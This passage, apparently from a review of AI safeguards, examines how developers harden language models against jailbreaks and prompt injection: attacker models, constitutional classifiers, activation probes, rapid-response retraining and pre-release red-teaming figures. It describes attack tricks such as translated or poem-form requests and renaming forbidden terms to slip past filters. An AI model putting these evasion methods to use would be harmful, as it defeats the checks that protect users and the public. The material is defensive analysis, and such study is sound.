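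GPT-Red could adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6 during this test, but it had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test. Two findings suggest that such an attacker might succeed. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat two defences that were trained on known injections, and Wallace and colleagues report that further self-play at OpenAI kept finding new threats that broke existing models.

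The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds. Contestants wrote those attacks in 2025 for other models, and the researchers reran them without adapting them to GPT-5.6's replies. The model's resistance didn't fully carry over to the next year's human attacks, even though those weren't adapted to its replies either. Attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests had an estimated success rate of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, with 15 attempts per scenario.

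Any harm to ordinary users is hard to judge. Wallace and colleagues say that they tested for over-refusal and that normal capabilities were unaffected, but they give no figures. A model hardened against injection could ignore instructions that its user wants it to follow. For example, someone who asks an assistant to work through the to-do list in a file wants it to follow the instructions in that file. Rewarding the defender for finishing the task should discourage this mistake, at least on tasks like those in training.

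### Filters trained on generated attacks

A filter is a separate classifier that reads the conversation and blocks harmful requests or answers. The developer can retrain it without changing the model, and it doesn't need to be good at any other task. But the developer needs many examples of what to block, including disguised ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic generates training data for a filter from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the filter should block or allow. A language model uses the list to write many example prompts and answers. A program then varies these, for example by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. For the "lantern" chatbot, the constitution might allow questions about lighting and forbid anything that reveals the code word. The training data would then include a harmless question about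 oil lamps, a plain request for the code word, and the same request in Spanish or as a poem. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new data.

The original system had two filters. One read the prompt, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the model partway through. The answer filter helps against strange prompts such as GCG suffixes, because the harmful answer is readable even when the suffix isn't. An attacker could respond by asking for the answer in a disguised form, which is one reason to filter the prompt too.

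Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak that drew out most of the forbidden answers in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic but needed 23.7% more computation. In a public challenge in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak for the protected system.

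*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that fixes a weakness in how the old filters process conversations. If a tester has got the "lantern" chatbot to call lamps "birds", a filter that checks only the answer will treat it as a sentence about a bird. The new *exchange classifier* checks the answer together with the conversation before it, so it can detect that "bird" means a lamp.

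Reading everything in context takes a lot of computation, so the new system works in two stages. Lightweight classifiers check all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. If the light check cost 1 unit, the strong check cost 100, and 2% of exchanges went to the second stage, the average cost would be:

1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units

That is about a thirty-third of the cost of using the strong check on everything. The system also uses linear probes, very simple classifiers that read the guarded model's own internal activity. If h is the list of numbers the model has computed at some point in the text, a probe calculates:

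score = w · h + b

Here w and b are weights learned from examples. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed h. Perez and Sharma combine the probes with classifiers that read the text, so an attacker must evade detectors that rely on different evidence. The complete system used 40 times less computation than their baseline exchange classifier.

The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. This measure isn't quite the same as the earlier 0.38 points, which counted only the refusals that the filters added, but the new system clearly causes fewer refusals. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. An attack could have got answers to some of the questions, or less detailed answers to all eight, and still have counted as a failure, so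 this result doesn't show that the system was never jailbroken.

Such filters now limit what the public can do with some of the most capable models. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict its use in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. These restrictions create another kind of over-refusal, since people who defend computer systems need much of the same help as people who attack them. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted defenders, which helps some legitimate users but not those outside the programme.

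For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also extended its safeguards to cover universal jailbreaks found through automated red-teaming, and added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. It hasn't published how much of the improvement came from each change.

### Responding to new jailbreaks after release

A filter can also learn from attacks that arrive after release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen only a few examples of a new jailbreak. A program gives each example to a language model, which writes many similar attacks, a step the paper calls proliferation. If someone gets the word "lantern" out of the chatbot with a seven-line poem, the program might produce the same trick with a recipe, a song and a list of street names. The developer then trains a filter on all these attacks.

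The best of the five methods tested retrained a filter on the generated prompts. After seeing one example of each jailbreak strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks from the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants less like the examples by a factor of more than 15. Generating more examples and using a better model to write them both improved the results.

The developer has to notice the first example, though. This is easy when people share jailbreaks online, but an attacker who keeps quiet may go undetected. For the most dangerous requests, a single success before the fix could be enough to do harm. Rapid response therefore works better alongside testing before release than in place of it. OpenAI does both with GPT-5.6. It says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, blocks them and then tests again, and that it will run automated red-teaming throughout the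 model's deployment.

### Testing before release

Developers describe their safety tests in a system card, a public report that accompanies a new model. The automated part of this testing has become very large. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 GPU searching for universal jailbreaks, which would take a thousand of these processors about a month. AISI still kept finding universal jailbreaks in its own tests before release. The published material doesn't show how much OpenAI had already fixed through the automated search by then, so it's unclear whether AISI found jailbreaks the search had missed or tested at an earlier stage.

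For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attacker models such as GPT-Red to write a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, then tested the model on them without the filters that protect it in use. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that hadn't contributed to Astra's training data, which makes the test a better check on whether Astra had learned more than one attacker's habits. OpenAI reports that Astra refused at a high rate across these tests, including 91.5% on the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

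Comparisons of this kind tend to favour the newer model. OpenAI acknowledges that the attackers wrote the fixed prompts to jailbreak its earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. Suppose two equally robust models each resist a random half of all attacks. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model will score 0% on them and the new one 50%. If OpenAI chose its cyber prompts similarly, the gap between 59% and 91.5% may also overstate the improvement.

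OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test avoids part of this problem because the attackers can react to each reply. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and says they differ considerably from the ones it trained on. The model passes only if it resists every attempt an attacker makes. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which is the best evidence in the card that its resistance to jailbreaks generalises.

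Resistance to prompt injection appears to have improved more in OpenAI's own tests than in Gray Swan's. The share of indirect injections that the model resisted in OpenAI's automated tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, about an 18-fold drop in failures. The success rate of Gray Swan's human-written attacks fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The rates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts single queries and Gray Swan allows 15 attempts. But if each attempt succeeded 0.21% of the time on average, as in OpenAI's tests, 15 independent attempts would succeed at most about 3% of the time, well below 8.5%. The human-written attacks were evidently harder for Astra to resist, perhaps because Gray Swan had selected them and perhaps because they were less like GPT-Red's.

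Astra resists 99.99% of the attacks in OpenAI's test of direct injections, and OpenAI considers the test saturated. A test that a model almost never fails can't show whether the next version is better. Outsiders can't run GPT-Red on Astra to check the figures, or on other companies' models for comparison, so they must rely on contests, commissioned testers and weaker attackers.

Astra's resistance doesn't seem to have come from refusing more. According to OpenAI, it handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI has trained it to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, which limits the extra refusals to a smaller group. That group probably includes some harmless users.

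Anthropic's results are more mixed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave bad answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service improved its behaviour, but developers who build on the model may not include them. On prompt injection, Anthropic reports that the earlier Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks.

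*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a collection of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and uses the results to make the model more resistant. The paper concerns prompt injection and doesn't show how well Gemini resists jailbreaks.

Resistance to jailbreaks can also fall from one version to the next. OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak, and in November 2026 it changed how readily they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), who reports this from the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the change only partly solved the problem.

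Outside testers found a related fault before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade biological screening. With OpenAI's filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra at the same stage. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so the filters compensated for a model that had become much less likely to refuse on its own in this task. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. With the filters off, the new version refused every request in that test.
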